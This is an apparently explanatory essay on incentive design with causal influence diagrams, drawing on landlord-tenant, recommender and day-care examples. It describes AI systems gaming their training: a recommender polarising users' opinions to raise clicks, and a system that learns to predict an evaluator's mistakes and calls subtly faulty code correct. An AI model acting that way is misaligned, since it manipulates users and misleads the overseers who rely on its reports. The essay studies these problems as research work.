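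A graph admits an impact incentive on $X$ if both $X$ and some utility node are downstream of the decision. They can be on separate branches, as the bill and the comfort are. The utility node has to be downstream because otherwise every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact compared with itself. Any variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive also passes this one.

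### The recommender and its users' opinions

The difference between means and side effects matters for a system that recommends posts on social media. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit each user's interests, and they reward it for clicks. They don't want it to push users towards more extreme opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worries that learning systems will do this.

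In the graph, the system's choice of posts affects clicks directly, and it also affects the user's later opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

$$\text{posts}\to\text{clicks},\qquad \text{posts}\to\text{influenced opinions}\to\text{clicks}.$$

The user's original opinions affect the influenced ones, and the system chooses posts using a model of the original opinions. The original opinions have value of control, but the system can't change them because they precede its decision. The influenced opinions are on a path from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them.

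As an example of how the incentive could work, suppose the system chooses between a balanced series of 100 posts, which leaves the user's opinions unchanged, and a polarising series, which shifts them.

| Series | Clicks with original opinions | Clicks with shifted opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 30 | 25 |
| Polarising | 20 | 45 |

A system that maximises real clicks picks the polarising series and gets 45 clicks. It would have got only 20 if the series had not changed the user's opinions. The system picks the series because of this change, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

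Designers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can change the reward. In the redesign that Everitt and colleagues describe, the reward is the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The reward is now 30 for the balanced series and 20 for the polarising one, so the system picks the balanced series. There is no longer a path from the influenced opinions to the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it has a reason to find posts that the user will like.

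This works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. If the designers train it on users who have read the whole polarising series, it may predict 45 clicks for that series because the training data already include the shift in opinions. The system would then choose the polarising series again. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey and colleagues suggest collecting the training data by showing only one post to each user.

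The original user's clicks are also hard to check, since nobody can observe how a person would have reacted to the fiftieth post if the first 49 had left their opinions unchanged. Carey concludes that experiments alone can't settle this and that the designers need further assumptions. He cites Carroll and colleagues, who give one set of assumptions for inferring a user's opinions from gradual changes in their behaviour.

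Another problem is that one variable may be a close substitute for another. Suppose the designers also reward the system for the number of political groups a user joins. The system then has a reason to influence membership, and polarising posts may be the best way to do it. Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable makes little practical difference if an incentive on a close substitute leads to the same decisions.

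The graph may also be wrong. If the designers retrain the prediction model every month on new clicks, today's influenced opinions affect next month's rewards. A graph that leaves out the retraining would miss this path. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know much of the structure because they chose the objective, but this doesn't tell them how posts affect people. Causal relationships can also change. Once a user joins a group, its members may influence the user's opinions more than the recommender does. A fixed graph can't easily show an arrow that exists only in some circumstances. Carey suggests that trees with a separate branch for each course of events might do this better, but analysts would need new tests for them.

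### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a wider class of methods that includes the redesigned recommender. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political opinions are an example, because designers may have no acceptable ranking of them to build into a reward. The computer that stores an agent's reward function is another, since an agent that changed the function could also remove any penalty for doing so.

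Rather than look for a better reward, Farquhar and colleagues tell the agent to ignore whatever its actions achieve through the delicate variables $\mathbf Z$. They pick a default action $\bar a$ and calculate what $\mathbf Z$ would be if the agent took it. They then score each possible action $a$ as if $\mathbf Z$ had those values:

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon).$$

The policy $\pi$ stands for what they expect the agent to do later. The agent maximises the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive. If the balanced series is the default, the polarising series scores 20, the number of clicks it would get with the original opinions. In the graph for this objective, no path leads from the action to the delicate variables $\mathbf Z$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any of them.

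There are several ways to choose values for $\mathbf Z$:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen under a policy that the designers trust.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate variables normally change.
- A *fixed state* keeps them as they are now. The recommender with a model of the user's original opinions works this way.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. In all three cases, the incentive returns if the chosen values depend, even indirectly, on the agent's action.

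One example of the method is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1, and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers fix the person's position as "on the path" when they score actions, pushing achieves nothing, and the agent takes the long path for 1.

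The agent still responds to what actually happens. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the new fixed position is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. An agent that acts at random a tenth of the time will sometimes push the person in by accident and then take the short path, so its average reward is 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable, but the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

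Path-specific objectives remove a system's incentive to influence delicate variables, but the system may still change them as a side effect. If the original user would have clicked on 35 of the polarising posts instead of 20, the redesigned recommender would choose that series over the balanced one, and the user's opinions would shift even though the system gained nothing from the shift. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*, which means that actions not aimed at the delicate variables are unlikely to harm them. A stable system can still be easy to change deliberately. Stability is hard to prove, though a single bad outcome can disprove it. In their simulation of a recommender, preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random.

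An *impact measure* discourages side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a variable is moved away from a baseline. The polarising series gets 45 real clicks, so with a penalty of 20 for shifting the user's opinions, its reward would be 45 − 20 = 25, less than the 30 for the balanced series. But the penalty also creates a new path from opinions to reward, which gives the system an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions close to the baseline, even if the user would have changed their mind for good reasons.

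Carey recommends choosing between the two methods according to what worries the designers. A path-specific objective is more suitable if they want to prevent manipulation but are happy for users to discover new interests. They need an impact measure if they want the system to protect users from extremist content that other people produce, because a system that ignores its effect on users' opinions has no reason to protect those opinions.

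### Several decisions, and the choice of what to call the agent

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at another. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9, where opening it is worth 1. The agent has a reason to set the second digit correctly only if it has set the first to 9. The path test can still rule out incentives if the analyst treats all decisions but one as ordinary variables. If no path leads from the remaining decision through $X$ to utility, that decision has no instrumental control incentive on $X$, whatever the agent does at the others.

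The result also depends on what the analyst treats as the agent's goal. In *Q-learning*, a system learns to estimate the future reward from each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst models the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, a path leads from its action through the next state of the world to the reward, so the agent may have an instrumental control incentive on that state. The analyst can also model only the part that selects actions, as an agent whose utility is the estimate. The next state is then no longer on a path to utility, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so influence on the next state looks like a side effect.

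Both diagrams describe the same program, which takes the same actions and could do the same harm. Training has fitted the program's estimates to the rewards that follow each action, so it can shape the next state effectively. An analyst who relied on the second diagram alone might wrongly conclude that the program posed little risk. Carey hopes that more basic rules for deciding which variables count as decisions will reduce this problem, but notes that such rules still depend on how the analyst divides up the system.

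## How are incentive decision processes and causal influence diagrams linked?

Incentive decision processes deal with preferences that the principal can't see, while causal influence diagrams deal with the effects of an agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction between mechanism design, which centres on private information, and their own work on causal structure. But they consider the two closely related at a high level, because both are about how to choose objectives and environments so that rational agents behave as intended.

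The landlord could use both approaches. An IDP helps her decide how much to offer for a cooler flat, but it assumes that she can see what the tenant does and that her offer has no other effects. A CID can reveal any other effects, but the diagram alone doesn't show how much she should offer.

Published papers provide several of the ideas needed to link incentive decision processes (IDPs) and causal influence diagrams. These include diagrams with more than one agent, a way to represent changes to an agent's goal, and a causal definition of what a payment rule rewards. The diagram of the heating IDP below and the calculations based on it combine these ideas for illustration and don't come from the papers.

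### Diagrams with more than one agent

In a *multi-agent influence diagram*, each decision or utility node belongs to one agent. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed these diagrams as an efficient way to represent and solve games. An agent picks a *decision rule* for each of its decisions, which gives an action for everything the agent might observe. The rules form a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could do better by changing only its own.

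The arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams don't have to be causal. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, require causal arrows and call the result a *causal game*. In their job-market example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on whether the worker went, but not on whether they are hard-working. The worker gains 5 by getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

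In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. The system might still have a rule of rejecting graduates, which doesn't affect the firm's payoff because there are none. Suppose a new law then sends every worker to university. If the system keeps its rule, it rejects them all, and the worker ends up with −1.5 on average. If the firm learns of the law first and adjusts the rule, it hires everyone, because a degree no longer carries any information and hiring everyone earns the firm 0.5 on average, while rejecting everyone loses it 0.5. The worker then ends up with 3.5.

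Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change a *post-policy* intervention, because the agents have already chosen their rules, and the second kind a *pre-policy* intervention. The two differ in what the agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of moves in the game.

To show this difference in a graph, Hammond and colleagues give every node an extra parent, its *mechanism variable*. This is the agent's decision rule for a decision node, and the probabilities or function that determine the node's value for any other node. Arrows between mechanism variables show what an agent takes into account when it chooses a rule, such as an arrow from the proportion of lazy workers to the hiring rule. A post-policy intervention changes an ordinary node, while a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable and can alter the rules of every agent that responds to it.

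Unlike an ordinary causal graph, this one can contain loops, since each agent's best rule may depend on the other's. A game may then have several equilibria, so a question about an intervention's effect may have several answers. For instance, if the law sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected utility can be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on the equilibrium.

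### An offer as a change to the agent's goal

An announced offer is a pre-policy intervention on the tenant's utility function. Without an offer, a month at 23°C is worth €90 to the tenant and a month at 20°C is worth €70. An offer of €30 for 20°C raises the value of a month at 20°C to €100. The tenant takes this into account when choosing a policy, so the change in the utility function changes the tenant's behaviour.

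If the landlord instead decides on the last day of the month to give €30 to any tenant who kept the flat at 20°C, she makes a post-policy intervention. She has changed the utility function in the same way, but the tenant chose a policy without knowing this. A tenant who kept the flat at 23°C gets nothing, while one who liked 20°C anyway is paid for what he would have done without the offer. The offer in a letter the tenant never opened fails for the same reason.

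The same distinction applies to the landlord's own policy. A landlord who commits to offering €20 every month can stop a forward-looking tenant from refusing in the hope of more, but only if the tenant knows about the commitment before deciding how to answer. If the landlord adopts the policy secretly, the tenant will still refuse the first offer.

An offer can also be an ordinary node, with arrows to the tenant's decision and utility. The utility function then takes the size of the offer as an input and stays the same from month to month. Both versions predict the same choice for a tenant who sees the offer before deciding. The second is more convenient for an IDP because the offer can change every month.

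### The heating IDP as a diagram

Two months are enough to show the pattern:

| Node | Type | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Structure node | None |
| First offer | Landlord's decision | None |
| First answer | Tenant's decision | Threshold, first offer |
| Landlord's belief | Structure node | First offer, first answer |
| Second offer | Landlord's decision | First offer, landlord's belief |
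| Second answer | Tenant's decision | Threshold, second offer |
| Tenant's surplus in each month | Tenant's utility | Threshold, that month's offer and answer |
| Landlord's cost in each month | Landlord's utility, with a minus sign | That month's offer and answer |

The diagram has no arrow from the threshold to either offer because the landlord can't see the threshold. It can affect her second offer only through the tenant's first answer and her belief.

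A strategic tenant cares about the surplus in both months. A myopic tenant considers only the current month's surplus when giving each answer, so the diagram represents this tenant as two agents with the same threshold.

Koller and Milch's *strategic relevance* explains why this difference matters so much to the landlord. One decision is strategically relevant to another if changing the rule for the first can change which rule is best for the second. Their test gives the first decision an extra parent that represents its rule. It then checks whether this parent is d-connected to any of the utilities that the second decision can affect, given the second decision and what the agent observes when making it.

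A myopic tenant only has to compare the current offer with the threshold, so the tenant's best answer doesn't depend on any other decision rule. The landlord's best second offer depends on how the tenant answers in both months, and her best first offer also depends on how she will choose the second. These dependencies don't form a loop, so she can work out the tenant's answers first, then her second offer, then her first. Reddi and Brunskill similarly treat the answers as given and calculate the offers backwards from the last round.

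A strategic tenant's best first answer depends on how the landlord will choose her second offer. Her best second offer depends in turn on how the tenant chose the first answer, because a refusal of €20 proves that an honest tenant needs €30 but may prove nothing about a strategic one. The landlord therefore can't solve for one decision rule at a time and has to look for an equilibrium. Koller and Milch's results guarantee that at least one exists if each party remembers its own past choices and observations.

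### What the threshold is worth to the landlord

To find the value of information of the threshold, the analyst adds an arrow from the threshold to the first offer. In this graph, knowing the threshold can have positive value because the threshold affects the landlord's cost through the tenant's answers. In the ten-month example, where costs are in units of €10, the landlord's optimal policy with a myopic tenant costs 31.33 on average, compared with 30 if the landlord knows the threshold. Knowing it is therefore worth 1.33, or about €13.

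The value is 0.67 for one month, 1 for two months and 1.33 for any longer tenancy. A landlord who could learn the threshold from the tenant's previous landlord should therefore pay no more than €13 to do so, even if she expects the tenant to stay for years.

If the tenant is strategic and as patient as the landlord, the landlord can do no better than commit to an offer of 2, which costs her 36.67 on average. Knowing the threshold would then be worth 6.67, or €67, five times as much.

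The threshold also has a response incentive, but only for the second offer. The landlord's best second offer is 3 if the tenant refuses 2, and 1 if the tenant accepts it. If the tenant's threshold were 3 instead of 2, the tenant's answer would change, and so would the landlord's second offer. The threshold can't affect the first offer because no path leads from the threshold to that offer.

### What the landlord's belief is worth to the tenant

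A myopic tenant has no instrumental control incentive on the landlord's belief. The belief affects only later offers, and the tenant doesn't count later surpluses, so no path runs from the belief to the utility the tenant is trying to maximise.

For a strategic tenant, there is a path:

$$\text{first answer}\to\text{landlord's belief}\to\text{later offers}\to\text{later surplus}.$$

The ten-month example shows how strong the incentive is. If the tenant is assumed to answer honestly from the second month on, the first answer can be treated as the only decision. Everitt and colleagues mention this way of reducing several decisions to one by fixing a policy for the later ones. The tenant's threshold is 1 and the first offer is 2.

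| First answer | Landlord's belief | Tenant's surplus over ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | As after an acceptance | 1 |
| Accept | As after a refusal | 19 |
| Refuse | As after a refusal | 18 |
| Refuse | As after an acceptance | 0 |

The outcomes in the first and third rows can happen, and the other two are nested counterfactuals. Refusing is the best answer and earns the tenant 18. If the tenant refused but the landlord believed what she would have believed after an acceptance, she would offer 1 from then on and the tenant would earn nothing. The whole benefit of refusing therefore comes from its effect on the landlord's belief.

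A tenant with a threshold of 3 has no such incentive. This tenant refuses the first offer honestly and earns no surplus whatever the landlord believes, because she never offers more than 3. The incentive is still present in the model as a whole, because the definition only requires it to matter in some situation that can arise.

In the recommender example, the designers removed an unwanted incentive by changing the system's reward. The landlord didn't design the tenant, but she can change her own policy, which is part of the tenant's environment. If she commits to the same offer every month, she removes the arrow that runs from her belief to her later offers, and the tenant's incentive disappears. If she only delays acting on an answer, the arrow stays, and the graph doesn't show that the incentive gets weaker for an impatient tenant.

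### Repeating the diagram every month

A diagram for ten months would need ten copies of most nodes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes a more compact model, in which a single causal diagram repeats every period and a discount variable sets the weight of later periods. A few variables carry information or resources from one period to the next. In the paper's example of a person who lives for two periods, the variable carried over is the money saved in the first. For the landlord, it would be her belief. The analyst can then solve the last period first and use its value to solve the period before it, as in an IDP.

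The model also doesn't require the decision-maker to form beliefs rationally. For example, the decision-maker could be a landlord who remembers only the last answer and offers 2 after an acceptance and 3 after a refusal. A tenant with a threshold of 3 would then refuse and accept in alternate months. In the ten-month example this would cost her 45, compared with 41 under the optimal policy that starts at 2.

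The model covers only one decision-maker, and the paper leaves models with several agents to future work. The model can therefore handle a landlord's myopic tenant, who responds by a fixed rule, but not a strategic tenant.

### When an offer rewards the wrong thing

So far the landlord could see the flat's temperature. Suppose instead that she sees only a reading sent by the thermostat, and she pays €20 for a month in which the reading stays at 20°C. The thermostat's menu lets the tenant enter a correction, intended for sensors that read too high. If he enters a correction of three degrees, the landlord receives a reading of 20°C while the flat is at 23°C. For the tenant, the effort and the worry about being discovered are as bad as losing €5.

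In the diagram, the tenant can affect the reading in two ways:

$$\text{tenant's settings}\to\text{temperature}\to\text{reading}\to\text{payment},\qquad \text{tenant's settings}\to\text{reading}.$$

Before the landlord's offer, the reading she receives did not affect the tenant's utility. Her offer adds the arrow from the reading to the payment, and so creates an instrumental control incentive on the reading.

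| Tenant's choice | Value to the tenant | Landlord's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 23°C, no correction | €90 | €100 |
| 20°C | €70 + €20 = €90 | €60 + €20 = €80 |
| 23°C with the correction | €90 + €20 − €5 = €105 | €100 + €20 = €120 |

The tenant enters the correction, and the landlord is €20 a month worse off than if she had offered nothing. A larger offer wouldn't help, because it makes the cool flat and the false reading more attractive by the same amount. The tenant prefers the cool flat only if the correction costs them more than €20, their acceptance threshold for 20°C. Any offer between €5 and €20 covers the correction but not a cooler flat.

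The false readings also mislead a landlord who follows the optimal policy for an IDP. She offers €20, receives a reading of 20°C and concludes that the tenant has accepted. She then tries €10, which also seems to work. According to her model, the tenant's threshold is at most €10 and the cool flat costs her €70 a month. In fact the threshold is €20 and she is paying €110, which she could discover by checking the gas bill.

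She could change the payment rule or the thermostat in several ways:

| Design | Tenant's best choice | Landlord's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| €20 for a reading of 20°C | 23°C with the correction | €120 |
| The same offer, with a lock on the menu | 20°C | €80, plus the lock |
| €30 for a low gas bill | 20°C | €85 |
| €24 if the reading is 20°C and the gas bill is low | 20°C | €80 |

Even an imperfect lock works if getting around it would cost the tenant more than €20. The tenant then still has a reason to influence the reading, but the cheapest way is to cool the flat.

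Paying the tenant for a low bill is the contract used earlier for hidden actions, where the bill is low with probability 5/6 at 20°C and 1/6 at 23°C. This contract makes the reading irrelevant, but it leaves the tenant with a surplus of €5 and gives them a reason not to air the flat.

The last rule combines two imperfect measures. A tenant at 23°C who enters the correction spends effort worth €5 for a one-in-six chance of €24, which is worth only €4 on average. A tenant at 20°C has a five-in-six chance of €24, or €20 on average, which is just enough to make up for the colder flat. The landlord therefore no longer has to leave the tenant any surplus.

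Rewarding predicted clicks instead of real ones worked for the recommender because its designers could see which posts it had chosen. The landlord can't see how warm the tenant keeps the flat, so any prediction of gas use would have to rely on the reading the tenant can alter.

The path test finds an instrumental control incentive on the reading in three of the four designs, including two that work well. To tell these three apart, the landlord has to know how the tenant can change the reading and what each way would cost.

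### Improvement and gaming

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal account of this problem. In their model, people know the rule by which an institution will judge them and change some of their features in response. Each person weighs the benefit of a better judgement against the cost of the change. If $Y$ is the quality that the institution cares about and $Y_{\Delta(f)}$ is what it would be after people have responded to rule $f$, then the rule's *improvement* is

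$$I(f)=\mathbb E\big[Y_{\Delta(f)}\big]-\mathbb E[Y].$$

A rule with a positive value encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages *gaming*. If $Y$ is the number of degrees by which the tenant cools the flat, the landlord's first rule has an improvement of 0, and the same rule with a lock has an improvement of 3.

The paper's main example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company's rule can raise the skill of its applicants. If skilled engineers merely contribute more, applicants who add contributions to impress the company don't become any more skilled. The correlation between contributions and skill would be the same in both cases.

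Miller and colleagues relate this to Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper, which is about the decision-maker's own incentives. In the university example, a CID shows whether a grade predictor has an incentive to use an applicant's school. Miller and colleagues would ask what the predictor gives the applicant an incentive to do, such as moving to another school or studying harder.

It might seem that an institution should use only features that cause the quality it wants. But a rule based on a mere effect can also encourage improvement. Suppose that practice raises skill and skill raises a test score, and that the rule rewards only the score. If a person raises practice by $a$ and the score by $b$, the cost in one version of the paper's example is

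$$\tfrac12\left(1.25a^2-ab+b^2\right).$$

The middle term makes it easier to raise the score and practice together than to raise the score alone. The best response is to raise the score by 1.25 and practice by 0.5, which raises skill by 0.5 on average. If the middle term were $+ab$, people would practise less and skill would fall by 0.5. The thermostat reading is likewise an effect of the temperature, and paying for a lower reading works when cooling the flat is the easiest way to get one.

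So the institution has to know both the causal graph and people's costs. Miller and colleagues prove that it can't avoid the problem of learning causal structure. They consider a procedure that takes data on features and quality, along with the cost of changing each feature, and either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Anyone with such a procedure could use it to find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, as long as they already knew which variables had an arrow between them.

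The proof uses the procedure to find the direction of one arrow at a time. Suppose we didn't know whether the temperature causes the reading or the reading causes the temperature. We make the temperature the quality to improve and set the costs so that the tenant can change only the reading. If the reading causes the temperature, some payment rule will cool the flat, and the procedure will find one. Otherwise no rule can cool it, and the procedure will report failure. The result therefore reveals the direction of the arrow. Passive observation can't determine the direction of arrows in general, so a procedure that always answered correctly would need causal knowledge from another source.

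The theorem assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average value of the effect. This assumption can fail, for example in a fair bet, where changing the stake changes the size of the wins and losses but not the average winnings. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds in a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

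They prove a similar result about costs. Earlier researchers often assumed that changes which improve a person's true quality are expensive and that all other changes are free. Writing down such a cost function requires knowing which changes improve that quality.

Miller and colleagues say that these are not hardness results, because an institution can obtain causal knowledge by experiment. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes designing good rules as equivalent to identifying the causal model, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. Miller and colleagues prove only that a general solution to the design problem would yield the directions of the arrows in the causal graph. A landlord who knows the whole graph still has to find out what the correction costs her tenant.

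Later researchers have learned about causes from how people respond to a rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes how Bechavod and colleagues experiment indirectly while the rule is in use, and how Harris and colleagues use the published rules as a source of variation. Both approaches apply to regression, where the rule predicts a number, not to classification. The landlord could do something similar by offering €20 for a low reading in randomly chosen months and comparing the gas bills. If the reading fell by three degrees in those months but the average bill stayed at €100, she would know that her money wasn't paying for a cooler flat.

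Whether an action counts as gaming also depends on who is judging, and Miller and colleagues note that the label usually reflects the institution's point of view. A tenant whose sensor hangs above a radiator might enter a correction to make the reading accurate, and would reasonably object if the landlord called this cheating.

### Rewarding honest answers

Developers face a similar problem when they reward an AI system for answers they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, because these are in the reports. They have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. The developers still want the system to say what it believes about the sunshine.

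The paper defines an answer as *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most likely. The two properties can differ, as when a football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy makes an honest mistake. To distinguish them, the paper uses one causal model for the world and another for the agent's beliefs about it.

If the reward depends on the truth, an agent that wants the reward does best by giving the answer it considers most likely, which is the honest answer. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent with enough information and capability. The required level of capability is based on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent able to act optimally under every change in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment.

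In practice, the reward depends on an evaluator's verdict, which can be wrong. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the developers reward a system for matching the labels. The system might report whether it believes the code is correct, or it might predict what the engineer would say. The paper calls the second kind of system an *evaluation simulator*.

If the engineer always misses a certain kind of fault and therefore mislabels 20 pieces, an honest system that spots every fault scores 980, while the simulator can score 1,000. The paper proves that when the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

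If the engineer makes no mistakes on the 1,000 pieces, both systems score 1,000 and the reward can't distinguish them. They disagree only later, when a fault is too subtle for the engineer. The honest system reports it and the simulator calls the code correct. The paper's impossibility theorem states that a training method may produce the simulator if two conditions hold:

- The evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other circumstances.
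- The method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

A landlord who has seen her tenant accept €20 similarly can't tell whether the tenant needs €10 or €20, but she can find out by offering €10. The developers have no such test, because the two systems differ in exactly the cases that the evaluator gets wrong.

The paper also explains why mechanism design doesn't solve the problem. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to them. This works for bidders with fixed preferences, and the auctioneer has to hand over the item every time, just as the landlord has to pay whenever the tenant accepts. Developers want a system that stays honest after training, when nobody rewards its answers, so they have to shape what the system itself aims for.

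These results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. They also assume that an honest answer is a single best guess rather than a set of probabilities. The theorems on learnable mistakes and on capable agents further assume that the agent makes one decision, that this decision affects only the agent's reward, and that no single policy is best in all circumstances. Even then, these theorems hold for almost all such diagrams, not all of them.

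The impossibility theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest result is. A real training method may favour one of the two systems, for instance because it is easier to learn, and the theorem doesn't cover such methods. Developers could also try to make training favour honesty by looking at more than the system's answers. The paper suggests research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a system.

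## Do people and AI systems respond as the models assume?

Incentive decision processes (IDPs) treat a payment as a simple addition to what the agent already gets from an action. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) assume the agent acts as if it maximises the utility in the diagram. Economists and psychologists have found situations in which the first assumption fails for people. Researchers have tested whether offers change AI systems' behaviour at all, and whether removing an incentive from a training objective also removes the behaviour the diagram predicts.

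### A fine that made parents later

Parents in Haifa, Israel, often collected their children from day care after closing time, so a teacher had to stay behind with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late arrivals at ten private centres for 20 weeks. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. These centres added the fines to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels and stopped fining parents at the start of week 17. The other four never had a fine.

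The fine made coming late worth 10 shekels less to a parent. In an IDP, this has the same effect as a payment of 10 shekels for coming on time, so lateness should have fallen or, at worst, stayed the same. Instead, it doubled:

| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

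Late arrivals fell to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, but rose to 17 by the fourth. A manager who judged the fine after one week might have thought it was working, although the drop was small enough to be chance.

Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine changed what parents believed about the centres. The contract gave a closing time but no penalty, so parents who were often late had to worry about something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. Once the centres introduced the fine, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. This would explain why lateness rose over several weeks, as parents tested whether anything else would follow, and why it stayed high after the fine ended. In an IDP, only the principal learns, by watching the agent's answers, but the parents in Haifa may also have learned something about the principal from the fine.

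The paper's title suggests another explanation. Coming late had meant imposing on a teacher, but the fine made it a way to buy extra child care at a low price. Economists call it *crowding out* when a payment or a fine weakens some other motive, such as guilt or goodwill.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks and kept records for each family. Lateness again rose at the six centres with a fine, and this time it rose further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine had the largest increase. The follow-up makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the same two researchers ran both studies.

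In a 2020 survey, by contrast, online respondents who imagined using a similar day-care centre said that a fine would make them late less often, and they went back to their original answers once the imagined fine ended. People might react differently to a real fine, but the survey is still a reason not to assume that most would react as the Haifa parents did. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has the effect they found in Haifa, and they expect that a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

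### Payments that were too small

A payment can backfire too. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, gave 160 students 60 shekels each to take a 50-question test in which the score depended mostly on effort. Students got either nothing more or an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

The students with no extra payment averaged 28.4 correct answers, while those who got 0.1 shekels per answer, less than three US cents, averaged 23.1. Larger payments raised the average to 34.7 for 1 shekel and 34.1 for 3 shekels.

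In a second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school pupils went from door to door to collect money for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs paid an amount equal to 1% of what they collected averaged 154, and those paid 10% averaged 219. Even the larger payment raised no more than an appeal to the pupils' sense of duty and a promise to publish each pair's result.

Much of the drop in performance under low pay came from people who hardly tried. In the test, 11 of the 40 students at the 0.1-shekel rate gave fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six of the 40 unpaid students and none at the higher rates. Without these students, the gap between the unpaid and the poorly paid shrinks from 5.3 answers to 2.4. Nine of the 30 pairs offered 1% collected nothing, compared with three of the unpaid pairs. These people mostly gave up instead of trying slightly less hard, rather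 like a tenant who refuses an offer.

The evidence that the small payments did harm is suggestive but not conclusive, with *p*-values of 0.09 in the test and 0.10 in the collection, both above the usual 0.05 threshold. Individual differences were also large. A reanalysis quoted on the blog Decision Science News found that the payments shifted the median score by at most 13 answers, while the best and worst students within a well-paid group were as much as 34 apart. A landlord with one tenant could easily mistake that tenant's unusual behavior for an effect of her offer.

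Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether principals would anticipate the problem. They promised 53 other students 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to pass on 0.1 shekels of it. Forty-six chose to pay. On the averages above, a principal who paid would keep 0.9 × 23.1, or about 20.8 shekels, compared with 28.4 for one who didn't. Even a payment that raised the average to 34.7 would have been worthwhile only below 0.18 shekels per answer.

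The effect of a payment also seems to depend on the task. FORRT's *Financial Rewards Do Not Stimulate Coproduction*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed result from 2025. Modest payments consistently made people more willing to help commission public services, and larger payments didn't increase their willingness further. But payments had little effect on people's willingness to help deliver the services. None of these experiments involved heating, so a landlord can't use them to estimate how likely her tenant is to react badly to a small offer.

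### What the landlord would get wrong

As before, a month at 23°C is worth €90 to the tenant and a month at 20°C is worth €70. Suppose the landlord asks for a cooler flat as a favour, and agreeing as a favour is worth another €25 to the tenant. If she offers any payment, the favour becomes a transaction and this €25 disappears.

| Landlord's offer for 20°C | Value of 20°C to the tenant | Tenant's choice | Landlord's cost |
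|---|---|---|---|
| A request, with no payment | €95 | 20°C | €60 |
| €10 | €80 | 23°C | €100 |
| €20 | €90 | 20°C | €80 |
| €30 | €100 | 20°C | €90 |

A landlord who follows the IDP policy from the ten-month example offers €20, which the tenant accepts, then €10, which the tenant refuses, and then goes back to €20. Over ten months this costs her €820, while a simple request each month would have cost €600. The tenant's answers fit a threshold of €20, so she can't detect the mistake from them.

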